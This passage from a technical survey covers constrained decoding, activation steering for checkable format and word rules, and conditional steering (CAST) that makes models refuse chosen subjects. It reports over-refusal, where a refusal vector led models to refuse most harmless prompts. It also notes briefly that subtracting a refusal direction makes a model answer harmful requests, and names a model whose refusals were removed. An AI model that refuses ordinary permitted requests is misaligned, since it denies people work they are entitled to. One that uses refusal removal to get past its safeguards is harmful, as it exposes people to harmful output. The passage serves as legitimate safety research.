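Across all six models, describing the schema lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered them by a further 9 to 28 points. The schema put the solution steps before the answer, so the models could reason before answering. These results are strong evidence that bad prompts do not explain the whole effect.

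The evidence does not show that token masks harm reasoning in general. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Reddy and colleagues counted an answer only if it was both correct and valid JSON. Compared with prompting alone, the mask lowered the 14B model's score from 91.1% to 86.4% but raised the 8B model's from 76.8% to 80.9%. Masks also greatly increased the share of correct tool calls in the XGrammar-2 tests.

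Part of the large loss on MATH500 may come from notation. Mathematical text often uses LaTeX, in which commands such as `\sqrt` start with a backslash. JSON requires that backslash to be doubled, so a strict grammar blocks the usual spelling of many commands. A model that learned to write `\sqrt` must then continue its reasoning from a spelling it is less familiar with. If this is the cause, the same mask would do less damage to answers that contain little LaTeX, such as a legal summary or a response about a refund.

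The models are also small and date from 2024. Many current models reason in free text before they start the constrained answer, which should help. Reddy and colleagues tested this on one 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, applying the mask only to the final answer, and its accuracy on MATH500 still fell from 63.2% to 51.2%. This result is a reason for concern, but one model of this size is weak evidence about the much stronger ones that companies now deploy.

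### Drafting freely before constraining

Reddy and colleagues propose a simple remedy, draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first answers in free text, then writes the answer again under the mask with the draft in its prompt. The draft settles the content before the mask applies and makes the required format more probable. On MATH500, drafting raised the 1B model's feasible mass, the probability it assigns to tokens the mask allows, from 0.46 to 0.82.

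The method improved accuracy for every model and benchmark tested. On GSM8K, the 14B model rose from 86.4% to 95.2%. On MATH500, however, all six models were still less accurate than their own drafts. In four smaller models, the second pass turned between 16% and 27% of correct drafts into wrong final answers. That rate is surprisingly high for a step that should do little more than copy, and it fits the suspicion that notation is part of the problem. The second pass almost never corrected a wrong draft.

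Some of the gain comes from letting the model write more. When Reddy and colleagues gave both methods the same total number of tokens, the 1.5B model's gain on MATH500 shrank from 23 points to 3, though the 1B model kept 9 of its 14 points. Using two passes added 13% to 46% to the running time. But masking alone took 2 to 11 times as long as unconstrained writing in that test, so the draft would take a larger share of the total with a faster masking engine.

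Low feasible mass can also warn that an answer may be wrong. Across sampled drafts, the sum of its logarithms had a correlation of 0.71 with whether the final answer was correct. An operator could record this sum and send answers with unusually low values to a person. But majority voting was better for choosing among five drafts. With the 3B model, it was correct 50.0% of the time, compared with 47.0% for choosing by feasible mass.

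### Going back after a dead end

Drafting mainly addresses the damage done by the format. Other remedies try to restore the model's original relative probabilities of valid answers. AdapTrack does this by backtracking. When the mask blocks a token, the algorithm recalculates how likely each earlier token should have been, given that this continuation is invalid. In the PyTorch example, the probability of starting with "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55% once "rank" turns out to be invalid. The algorithm therefore keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%. Otherwise it goes back and replaces "matrix" with another token, most likely the start of "linalg".

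Li and colleagues prove that this gives the right proportions among the answers AdapTrack has explored. The benefit is largest where the model prefers names that are no longer valid. When they asked Qwen2.5 Coder 7B for functions that had moved to a new location in the TensorFlow library, it got 7% right without constraints, 18% with a mask and 55% with AdapTrack. On HumanEval, a general programming test, the gain over masking was smaller, from 64.2% to 69.2%. In their tests on function names, going back at most two to eight tokens gave most of the benefit. An application that displays text as the model writes it would have to hold back about that many tokens.

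Grammar-aligned decoding also records dead ends, but it uses them only to improve later answers to the same request, so its first answer is no better than one from ordinary masking. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers for each of 14 small grammars. On 11 of them, the distribution of answers from grammar-aligned decoding was still further from the correct one than the distribution from masking. Grammar-aligned decoding took 16.6 seconds per answer, compared with 3.0 for masking. With a full grammar for SQL, the database query language, a single answer took about 84 minutes. The developers of a competing method ran these tests, but Li and colleagues, who developed another, also found no overall advantage over masking.

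### Estimating the chance of a valid ending

Özgü and colleagues estimate h in advance. For each grammar, they have the language model write 1,000 answers without constraints and record the parser's state at every token and whether the complete answer was valid. They then train a small statistical model to predict validity from the parser's state, which takes at most five minutes. During generation, the software still applies the mask, so the limit remains hard, but it also multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction.

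Their simpler version, a logistic regression, came closer to the correct distribution than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars and reduced the average distance by about three-quarters. It took 2.5 seconds per answer, slightly less than masking, probably because its answers were shorter. It did better than masking on three of four SQL queries and worse on the fourth. The tests measured only how closely the method reproduced the model's preferences, not whether the answers were right, and reproducing a weak model's preferences faithfully may still produce poor answers.

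Dang and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo sampling, in which the model writes several partial answers side by side. After each token, the algorithm weights every partial answer, then copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. With an ordinary mask, the weight is the feasible mass. In the three-digit example, a string that starts with 10 gets half the weight of one that starts with 00 or 01, which restores the correct probability of 1/3 each. With few partial answers, these probabilities are only approximate, but they become more accurate as the number of partial answers grows.

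One improved version of the "proposal", the rule for suggesting each next token, also blocks any token after which the answer could no longer be completed in the space that remains. Ordinary masking can leave an answer cut off at the maximum length. With four partial answers and a limit of 128 tokens, ordinary masks gave valid JSON function calls 95.3% of the time, and the stricter masks did so every time. The stricter masks made generation 10% slower than with no constraint, compared with 8% for ordinary masks. The method works only for formats that a finite-state machine can describe, so it does not cover unlimited nesting.

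A slower version adds a small statistical model that approximates h. It took 3 to 10 times as long as unconstrained generation and did not always help. On SQL queries with only one partial answer, it scored 56.2%, while an ordinary mask scored 59.8%.

### Training the model to the grammar

All these methods leave the model unchanged. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) instead trains it to prefer good answers within the grammar. The model writes several valid answers to each input, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each answer by how likely it is given the input and by how well the copy could reconstruct the input from it. The second score penalizes answers that are plausible but uninformative. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, without labeled examples.

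Over three tasks and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method improved on masking by an average of 9.8 points. It replaces the original model's preferences with whatever the two scores reward, rather than restoring them, so a badly chosen score can make results worse. When Tuccio and colleagues used only the second score, the 8B model's result for recognizing names in text fell from 75.2 to 59.7. Training with both scores gave 78.7 on that task, still below the 85.7 reached by a model without this training that compared several candidate answers. Each new grammar also requires new training, which makes the method a poor fit for agents whose tools change from one request to the next.

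The table gives one result for each remedy tested for answer quality. The tasks differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Remedy | Test | Masking alone | With remedy | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free draft first | MATH500, 14B model | 47.6% | 58.6% | A second pass |
| AdapTrack | Real TensorFlow code, 7B model | 35.6% | 49.3% | About 20% to 60% more runs of the model in a related test |
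| Eight partial answers, ordinary mask | SQL queries, 8B model | 59.8% | 67.2% | About eight times the generation |
| Eight partial answers, estimate of h | SQL queries, 8B model | 59.8% | 69.1% | The same, plus slower generation of each token |
| GrammarRL | Sign-language transcription, 8B model | 61.1 (BLEU) | 75.4 (BLEU) | Training for each grammar |

BLEU measures how much a text overlaps with a reference translation. The two SQL rows show that most of the gain came from writing eight partial answers, and only about two points came from the better proposal.

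An operator's choice of method also depends on access to the model. AdapTrack, the estimates of h and sequential Monte Carlo sampling need the model's probabilities at every step, and GrammarRL needs its weights. Customers of a closed model usually have neither, but they can request an unconstrained draft in one call and a version that fits the schema in the next. They can also leave the schema out, check each answer with a parser and retry the failures, which takes few extra calls if the model usually gets the format right.

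## Steering a model toward format, length and word rules

Masks and retries act on a model's output, while steering is meant to make the model itself more likely to comply. Researchers usually apply steering to traits such as honesty or tone, which only a learned judge can score. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, tried it on rules that a program can check, such as "answer in lowercase" or "do not use this word". A mask can enforce some of these rules too, so the two approaches can be compared directly.

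### Building the vector

The method starts with pairs of prompts. One prompt is a plain request, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", and the other is the same request with a rule added, such as formatting the output as JSON. The software runs the model on both prompts and records the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the answer begins. The difference between the two recordings reflects the rule, plus some noise from the particular request. Averaging the differences over many requests removes most of the noise.

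If x is the activation without the rule and x⁺ the activation with it, then for N pairs

v = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

u = v / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The vector u has the same direction as v and a length of 1. Researchers call this method difference in means.

The next choice is how much of u to add. Some activations already lie far along this direction, so a fixed amount would push them too far. Stolfo and colleagues therefore measure each activation's projection, h·u, which is how far it extends along u. They also compute z̄, the average projection on prompts that contain the rule. For a new activation h, the strength c and the steered activation h′ are

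c = z̄ − h·u

h′ = h + c·u

Because u has length 1, the projection of h′ is always exactly z̄.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and adding the rule changes (1, 2) to (3, 6) for one request and (3, 1) to (7, 5) for another. The differences are (2, 4) and (4, 4), their average is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The two activations with the rule have projections of 6.6 and 8.2, so z̄ is 7.4. A new activation of (2, 1) has a projection of 2.0, so c is 5.4 and the steered activation is (5.24, 5.32), whose projection is 7.4. For an activation with a projection of 7.0, c would be only 0.4.

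The software does this at a single layer for every token, partly because models tend to follow their instructions less closely as an answer gets longer.

### Choosing the layer

Stolfo and colleagues tried steering at a range of layers on separate prompts and measured how often the answers complied with each rule. They also used GPT-2 to measure each answer's perplexity, which is low when a text is easy to predict. Very low perplexity is a sign of repetition, so they ruled out any layer that produced even one such answer. They chose the remaining layer with the highest compliance, but if no layer did better than the unsteered model, they did not steer for that rule.

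This procedure takes little compute but gives noisy scores. It used only eight prompts for each format rule, so one additional success raised a layer's score by 12.5 points. For word rules, the search also covered several steering strengths, because the formula sometimes gave a value too low to affect the output.

### Format rules

The main test used 163 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The prompts covered rules such as writing in lowercase, avoiding commas, answering in a given language and producing JSON. The models were Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

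Without a written instruction, the models complied by accident about 10% of the time. Steering raised this to about 30%, and the improvement was statistically significant for all four models. Mistral gained the least. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists Mistral's published result as 14.1% and reports 19.8% from a rerun of the method.

Before steering, the models followed a written instruction between 60% and 90% of the time. Stolfo and colleagues report that adding a vector produced a notable gain in two of the four models, but only Phi-3's was statistically significant. The vector was therefore a poor substitute for a written instruction and only sometimes a useful addition to one.

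Results varied greatly by rule. For writing entirely in capitals or lowercase, steering alone worked better than a written instruction in Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma. These rules require the same thing at every token. Steering did poorly when the rule required a particular closing sentence, because the sentence differed from prompt to prompt and the vector averaged over all of them. It also failed when the answer needed a title in double angle brackets. The vector sometimes pushed the model so strongly toward the brackets that it wrote strings of them.

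To check whether steering damaged the answers, Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write up to five yes-or-no questions about each request, such as whether an essay covered the relevant history. The quality score was the share of questions that GPT-4o then answered yes. Steering alone lowered the average score about as much as adding a written instruction did. Using steering on top of the instruction lowered the score slightly further in most models.

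These averages include some bad failures. A story steered toward capital letters repeated the same sentences about its villain's redemption, and its score fell from 1 to 0.4. An answer about the 13 American colonies listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among them. The story still satisfied its format rule. Tuning the steering strength against an exact checker can therefore select settings that ruin the rest of the answer, because the checker measures only the rule.

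### Length rules

One vector can serve many length rules. Stolfo and colleagues built a vector for conciseness from instructions such as "be brief" and set its strength by hand. When they asked Phi-3 for a movie plot, it wrote 324 words without steering and 228, 203, 81 and 23 words at strengths of 5, 10, 20 and 40.

They also tested written limits of one to five sentences on 200 requests. Adding the conciseness vector at a strength of 20 significantly improved compliance with all five limits. In another test, they built a separate vector for each exact number of sentences, and compliance improved significantly for four of the five.

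Steering with the conciseness vector makes the model write more concisely from the start, but it does not track the number of sentences, so some answers still exceed the three-sentence limit. Software can count the sentences and apply a mask that forces the answer to end after the third, but this may leave the answer incomplete. An operator could use both, with steering to keep most answers within the limit and the mask to cut off the rest.

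Stolfo and colleagues also combined vectors to steer Phi-3 toward a format and a shorter length at once. They added each vector at its own layer, and compliance with both rules rose. Vectors built on the instruction-tuned Gemma models also worked on the base versions. For the smaller Gemma, they worked better than vectors built on the base model itself.

### Banning a word

Stolfo and colleagues found that a steering vector built from prompts that say not to use a word often made the word more likely. They multiplied each vector by the model's final readout matrix to see which tokens it favored. The vector for avoiding "fish" favored "fish", "Fish" and "marine", and the one for avoiding "congress" favored "Congress", but the one for avoiding "adult" favored "youth" and "child". A likely reason for the failures is that an instruction not to mention fish still activates the model's representation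 of fish, and the average difference used as the vector captures the topic more strongly than the prohibition.

They therefore built a vector from instructions to include the word and subtracted it, which worked better than adding the exclusion vector. On 117 test prompts, this significantly reduced banned words in both Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma when the prompt did not state the ban. When the prompt stated the ban, only Gemma improved significantly. In one example, a user asked for the steps to document something in the business software SAP without using the word "step". The model wrote "By following these steps" without steering and "By following this comprehensive guide" with it. Subtracting more of the vector increased compliance but gradually lowered the quality score.

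A mask can make the same ban a hard limit, but exactly what it covers has to be specified. For the word "step", the table compares two masks to a subtracted vector. The last column gives reasonable expectations, not measurements.

| What the model might write | Mask on the token "step" | Mask that tracks letters | Subtracted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "step" as one token | Blocked | Blocked | Less likely |
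| "step" after a space | Allowed unless listed | Blocked | Less likely |
| "Step" or "STEP" | Allowed unless listed | Blocked if it ignores case | Probably less likely |
| "st" followed by "ep" | Allowed | Blocked | Probably less likely |
| "steps" | Allowed unless listed | The operator decides | Probably less likely |
| "stage" or "phase" | Allowed | Allowed | Possibly less likely |

The fourth row matters because a model may still spell a banned word with shorter tokens after a mask removes the word's usual token. Software that tracks the letters of the finished text catches the word whatever tokens the model uses.

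Words that span several tokens need the same care. A vocabulary might split "urbanization", one of the words Stolfo and colleagues tested, into "urban" and "ization". Masking "urban" would also block "urban planning", and masking "ization" would block "organization". The software has to block "ization" only when it follows "urban".

A mask that blocks every spelling of a word still allows synonyms. If the rule is only that a certain string must not appear, a synonym such as "stage" complies. If the operator wants the model to avoid the subject, synonyms make the mask easy to get around, and a vector might help because it also affects related words. The vectors for "fish" and "congress" also favored tokens for marine life and for parliaments and legislation. If the inclusion vectors are similar, subtracting one would discourage related words too, which would help with a ban on a subject but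 would be an unwanted side effect in a ban on a single word.

For a simple ban on a string, masking is clearly better than steering. It allowed far fewer violations in the earlier Taboo experiment, and even a better steering vector would be only a soft limit.

### Steering toward valid JSON

JSON is a harder test of steering because one misplaced character makes the whole answer invalid. In *From Golden Gate Bridge to Broken JSON*, Panahi (2026) had Qwen2.5-0.5B find personal information, such as names and email addresses, in a text and return it as a JSON list. Panahi steered the model by adding a vector at four neighboring layers. The vector was the average difference between the activations for 100 good and 100 bad examples. The table gives the results on 500 test texts. F1 combines the share of reported items that were correct with the share of correct items that the model found.

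| Model | Method | Valid JSON | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 86.8% | 7.7% |
| Base | Steering | 24.4% | 1.5% |
| Fine-tuned | None | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| Fine-tuned | Mask, then repair | 100% | 85.8% |

The 24.4% and 100% rows use different models, so the difference between them is not due to the mask alone. The mask was applied to a model that had been trained on the task and already produced valid JSON 98.0% of the time. Reaching 100% also required a repair program, which fixed 13.8% of the answers. Panahi attributes these failures to answers being cut off at the maximum length. Without the repairs, the masked model would have produced valid JSON less often than the unmasked one. Masking also made each answer take 82% longer, though the grammar engines described earlier are much faster than this homemade masking program.

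Steering also made fine-tuned models worse at producing valid JSON. In a version with only four layers trained, the rate of valid JSON fell from 67.4% to 42.2%. A fully fine-tuned model reached 96.6% in an earlier run without steering and 36.8% with it.

Still, this was one practitioner's test of one small model on one task. It shows that this vector did serious damage at these layers and strengths, but not that steering is unsuited to JSON. Several choices may have contributed. The bad examples included valid JSON with the wrong contents, so the vector mixed differences in format with differences in content. Adding it at four consecutive layers compounds its effect. Panahi also tried four fixed strengths instead of setting the strength from the activations, and does not report which one produced the 24.4%.

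Other evidence suggests that the damage was not due to chance. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) describes steering along a general direction for complying with prompts. At the stronger of two settings, accuracy on IFEval's format rules fell from 45% to 12% in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 53% to 37% in Llama 3.1 8B, but barely changed in Qwen2.5 7B. Stolfo and colleagues also had little success with JSON, finding no layer worth steering in three of their four models without a written instruction.

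### Can steering keep track of brackets?

Panahi explains the failure by distinguishing meaning from syntax. On this account, steering can make text more or less formal, or more or less like JSON. But valid JSON depends on facts that change with every token, such as whether a quotation mark is still open and how many brackets need closing, and a fixed vector doesn't contain that information.

Stolfo and colleagues found that the tokens their JSON vector favored most included the opening brace and the word "json". Favoring these tokens helps at the start of an answer but hurts when the next character should be a closing brace. This is also consistent with their results for individual rules, where steering worked well for lowercase text but poorly for titles in brackets.

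But nesting is an unlikely explanation for Panahi's own result. The task required a list of simple objects, which never goes more than two levels deep, and the broken answer shown in the article has misplaced quotation marks rather than miscounted brackets. The base model already handled the format fairly well, getting it right 86.8% of the time, so the vector impaired an ability the model already had.

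The proposed contrast with meaning was not well supported either. Panahi also steered for formality, technical vocabulary and helpfulness, and only helpfulness improved (p = 0.042). After three tests at several strengths each, one result that close to the usual 0.05 threshold is weak evidence.

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence on brackets. It tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters on short lines of code that needed one to four closing parentheses. Some models got every four-parenthesis case wrong, yet many contained parts that reliably handled more than one of the four cases. In CodeLlama 7B, one attention head (a unit that brings in information from earlier tokens) was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96%. The errors arose because the output of less reliable parts outweighed that of the reliable ones.

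Rai and colleagues then changed the model's activations by multiplying the output of the most reliable parts by between 1.1 and 2. Bracket-matching accuracy rose from 0% to about 100% in some models, with no loss on a general programming test. Their bracket test used one template and at most four parentheses, which is much simpler than a large JSON object. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a construction for a model that checks nested brackets up to any chosen depth, so activations can in principle support this kind of tracking.

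An attention head's output depends on the text so far, so amplifying it strengthens a different signal at each position, while a fixed vector adds the same signal everywhere. Panahi's explanation is therefore a fair account of what a fixed vector lacks, but it is too broad as a claim about steering in general.

### Steering that adapts to each token

Several newer methods vary the intervention as the model writes. Heyman and Vandeputte first measured how a written instruction changes the model's activations. They ran the same answer through the model with and without the instruction and compared the activations at every token. The instruction changed some activations a lot and others hardly at all. The largest changes came at the boundaries between sentences and at points where the answer could plausibly continue in different ways.

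They then trained a small function to set the strength from the activation itself:

h′ = h + α × λ(h) × v

λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Here α is the overall strength, and v, w and b are learned from answers in which the model followed the written instruction. If w·h + b is negative, λ is zero and the method does not steer the token. The method of Stolfo and colleagues also varies its steering strength, but only to bring every token to the same level.

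The table shows compliance with IFEval's format rules. Heyman and Vandeputte averaged the results across rule types and reran the older method for the comparison.

| Model | No rule, no steering | Stolfo's method | Learned strength | Written rule | Written rule + Stolfo's method | Written rule + learned strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9% | 29.0% | 62.8% | 72.5% | 81.7% | 89.8% |
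| Gemma 2, 2B | 10.6% | 39.1% | 54.9% | 66.8% | 79.0% | 83.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 19.8% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 62.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 11.4% | 30.8% | 66.1% | 85.7% | 88.7% | 93.1% |

The learned strength closed much of the gap between steering and a written rule, and combining the two worked best for every model. For Mistral, however, adding steering to the written rule lowered coherence from 81.5 to 75.5, as scored by a judge from 0 to 100. The score hardly changed for the larger Gemma. Five of the twelve format rules take a value, such as the number of sections, and a single vector for "use sections" cannot specify whether the user wants two or three.

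Another approach checks every steered token before accepting it. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, increase the model's attention to the written instruction. At each step, they check the original model's probability for the steered model's most likely token. If it is less than a set fraction of the original model's highest token probability, they halve the number of steered layers and try again. If no version passes, they use the original probabilities.

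Kang and Kim's method raised the share of IFEval prompts on which the model followed every rule from 73.5% to 78.8%, but the model generated about 16% fewer tokens per second. Two earlier methods that also shift attention toward the instruction, but at a fixed strength, lowered the share to 66.7% and 59.7%. On grade-school math problems with a required format, one of these earlier methods raised format compliance from 79.2% to 98.8% but lowered the share of correct answers from 82.7% to 38.0%. Kang and Kim's method reached 99.1% format compliance and 86.9% correct answers.

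Their safeguard would weaken a strict ban. If the model gives a forbidden word a probability of 0.9, there may be no alternative plausible enough to pass the check, and the software will then fall back on the original probabilities. This protects the quality of the text, but it lifts the ban when the model is most likely to use the forbidden word.

Steering usually needs a new vector for each rule. *DIAL* (2026) describes an adapter, a small added network, that reads the rule as text and works out a new change to the activations at every token. It learns from a slower method that runs the model both with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference:

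p(α) ∝ p(without)^(1−α) × p(with)^α

At α = 1, this is the same as ordinary prompting. At α = 2, if the instruction doubles a token's probability, that token gets four times its original weight before rescaling. The slower method runs the model twice for every token, while the adapter needs one run and kept 96% to 99% of normal output speed on Gemma 2 9B.

The adapter alone raised that model's score on the full set of 541 IFEval prompts from 9.6% to 53.8%. A written instruction alone brought the score to 72.8%, and combining the two at the same adapter setting brought it to 77.4%. At a weaker setting, adding the adapter to the instruction helped five of six models. On the sixth, Qwen2.5 7B, the strongest setting improved compliance with rules about particular words and positions but reduced it for rules about the whole answer, such as its length.

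Even with the adapter's 77.4% pass rate, more than one prompt in five ends with a broken rule. But every IFEval rule has an exact checker, so an operator can reject failures and try again. If every prompt had the same chance of passing, the written instruction alone would need an average of 1.37 tries, and adding the adapter would cut that to 1.29. The saving is small, and the operator would still need the checker to guarantee that accepted responses follow the rules.

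## Refusing chosen subjects with conditional steering

A program can check exactly whether text is lowercase or contains a banned word, but not whether it gives legal advice. A bank that wants its assistant to discuss loans but decline legal questions therefore needs a system that recognizes legal questions and makes the model refuse them. Conditional activation steering (CAST), a method from Lee and colleagues, does both through the model's own activations, using one vector to detect the subject and another to cause the refusal.

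### Why a refusal vector alone refuses too much

A refusal vector is a steering vector that makes refusals more likely. To build one, Lee and colleagues combined 100 harmless instructions, such as a request to explain dark matter, with 100 pairs of openings for the answer. One opening in each pair refuses ("Sorry I can't") and the other complies ("Sure! Let me"). Both openings follow the same instruction, so the contrast between them captures the difference between refusing and complying, but almost nothing about which requests deserve a refusal.

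Adding this vector to every activation pushes the model to refuse a question about the euro as strongly as a request for help with a crime. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open model that rarely refuses anything, the vector raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 98.0%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.0% to 91.8%. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Arditi and colleagues with showing the same effect in 2024, and with showing that subtracting the direction makes a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports large increases in refusals for a Llama model, moderate ones for a Qwen model and smaller ones for a Gemma model, so operators have to tune the vector's strength for each model.

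One possible remedy is to adjust the vector so that it changes the model's responses to harmless prompts less. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) start with an ordinary refusal vector and change it step by step. They try to make the model's later activations match those of the steered model on harmful prompts and those of the unsteered model on harmless ones. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 7B, with harmless prompts that models tend to mistake for harmful.

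| Vector | Harmless prompts fully answered | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Ordinary refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| Adjusted vector | 61.3% | 27.5% |

The adjusted vector more than reversed the damage on harmless prompts, but it kept only about a quarter of the safety gain. The software still adds the same vector to every prompt, so any difference in its effect between prompts must come from how the later layers process it.

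### A gate for the refusal vector

CAST adds the same refusal vector, but only when a prompt meets a condition. It recognizes these prompts with a condition vector, c, built from activations on prompts that meet the condition and prompts that don't. Lee and colleagues average the activations over all the tokens of each prompt, then take as c the direction along which the two groups vary most.

When a new prompt arrives, the software reads the activation h at one layer and finds its projection onto c, the part of h that lies along c:

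p = ((h·c) / (c·c)) × c

It then computes the cosine similarity between h and this projection:

s = (h·p) / (‖h‖ × ‖p‖)

The score s is 1 if h lies entirely along c and close to 0 if h is almost perpendicular to it. The last step compares s with a threshold θ:

h′ = h + f(s) × α × v

where f(s) is 1 if s is above θ and 0 otherwise. The function f works as a gate. When it is 0, the refusal vector v has no effect and the model answers as usual.

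Suppose c is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. An activation of (3, 4) has a projection of (3, 0) and a length of 5, so its score is 3/5, or 0.6, and the gate opens. An activation of (5, 12) has a larger projection, (5, 0), but its length is 13, so its score is only 0.38 and the gate stays closed. The score depends on the activation's direction and not on its size. (In practice, Lee and colleagues first pass the projection through a function that compresses large values, which they found made the gate more predictable.)

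The gate can also open for scores below the threshold, since the condition vector only has to separate the two groups of prompts. In Hermes 2 Pro, harmful prompts had the lower scores at layer 7, so the gate for them opens when the score at that layer is under 0.048.

Conditional activation steering (CAST) checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, CAST applies the refusal vector to every token of the answer. Otherwise it leaves the whole answer unsteered, even if the answer moves into a subject the model should refuse. For example, a customer might ask a bank's assistant for a polite letter to a landlord, and the model might add advice about the tenant's rights. CAST would not catch this, because the request did not look like a legal question.

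### The search for a threshold

An automatic grid search sets the gate by trying many combinations of layer, threshold and whether the gate opens above or below that threshold. It keeps the combination with the highest F1 score on the training prompts, which favors a gate that opens for most matching prompts and few others. Lee and colleagues search only the first half of the layers. They choose the refusal vector's layers and strength by hand, and for Hermes 2 Pro they added the vector at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24. They report that most of their experiments take less than an hour to reproduce, and that the grid search takes up most of that time.

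Thresholds do not carry over between models. Useful values for Hermes 2 Pro were between 0 and 0.1, while the gate for harmful prompts in another open model, Zephyr, worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. The threshold with the highest F1 may also be wrong for a company if a missed request does it much more harm than an unnecessary refusal. Such a company should move the threshold so that the gate opens more often.

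### Results on seven models

Lee and colleagues tested a gate for harmful prompts of any kind, using 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build it. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, vector everywhere | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, vector everywhere | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
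| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8% | 99.1% | 83.3% | 2.4% | 98.6% | 3.0% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 1.5, 1.8B | 45.8% | 100.0% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen 1.5, 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

The gate removed nearly all the unnecessary refusals and kept most of the necessary ones. Several of the steered models refused harmful prompts more often than Llama 3.1 8B, a safety-trained model that refused 76.2% of them. CAST also worked on NeuralDaredevil, a model whose creator had removed its tendency to refuse.

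With steering, Hermes 2 Pro still answered one harmful prompt in six. Even a small rate of unnecessary refusals matters when most requests are harmless. If 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, the rates in the table imply about 83 correct refusals and 238 unnecessary ones with steering, compared with 19 and 99 without it.

The test was also fairly easy. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions from the Alpaca collection and were very different from the harmful ones. The harmful test prompts came from the Sorry-Bench benchmark, and a language model had written the training prompts as variations on prompts from the same benchmark. Lee and colleagues also counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any listed word or phrase, such as "harmful" or "illegal", so an answer that warned that a request was illegal and then complied would count as a refusal.

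### Combining conditions with "or" and "not"

The same method can enforce rules about particular subjects. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary instructions to be about legal opinions, health, crime, hate speech or sexual content, and built a condition vector for each subject. An operator can join conditions with "or", as in "if the prompt is about hate speech or legal opinions, refuse". Each condition has its own layer and threshold, and the refusal vector is applied if any condition is met. Lee and colleagues used this to make Llama 3.1 8B refuse legal and health questions as well as the hate speech and crime prompts it already refused.

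Each added condition can cause more false alarms. If each of five conditions is wrongly triggered by 2% of harmless prompts, and the errors are independent, 9.6% of harmless prompts will trigger at least one (1 − 0.98⁵).

Reversing the comparison negates the condition. A rule such as "if the prompt is not about health, refuse" restricts an assistant to one subject without listing the others, so it also covers subjects nobody anticipated. In the experiments, such rules also led models to refuse prompts about gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware, which Lee and colleagues had not used to build the vectors. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that read both images and text. It reports that steering consistently led to few refusals of permitted questions, while a prompt assigning the model a role led to many in some subjects.

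Restricting a model to one subject works less well when that subject resembles others. Lee and colleagues measured resemblance by using a separate model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then comparing the average distances between subjects. The further a subject was from the others, the more reliably the steered model refused prompts about other subjects. Hate speech was distinctive, so a model restricted to it refused other prompts more often than a model restricted to legal opinions.

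This is a problem for a rule against legal advice, because legal information is such a similar subject. Lee and colleagues' training prompts for "legal opinion" included one request for three aspects of copyright law and another for a summary of intellectual property laws, neither of which asks for advice. A gate built from such prompts detects legal subjects in general, so it would also stop the bank's assistant from explaining what a loan contract is. The bank could build a narrower condition vector by contrasting requests for advice with requests for information, but the finding about similar subjects suggests that the gate would then make more mistakes.

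### Gates that stay open or closed

*C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports tests of CAST on the same five subjects with six other models, with widely varying results. The table shows refusals under a rule against helping to plan crimes.

| Model | Crime prompts, unsteered | Crime prompts, CAST | Harmless prompts, CAST | Harmless prompts, vector everywhere |
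|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 42.2% | 81.8% | 1.8% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 25.4% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 44.4% | 65.4% | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 32.8% | 77.0% | 3.8% | 22.2% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 31.6% | 79.4% | 19.0% | 49.6% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 34.8% | 78.4% | 19.4% | 68.0% |

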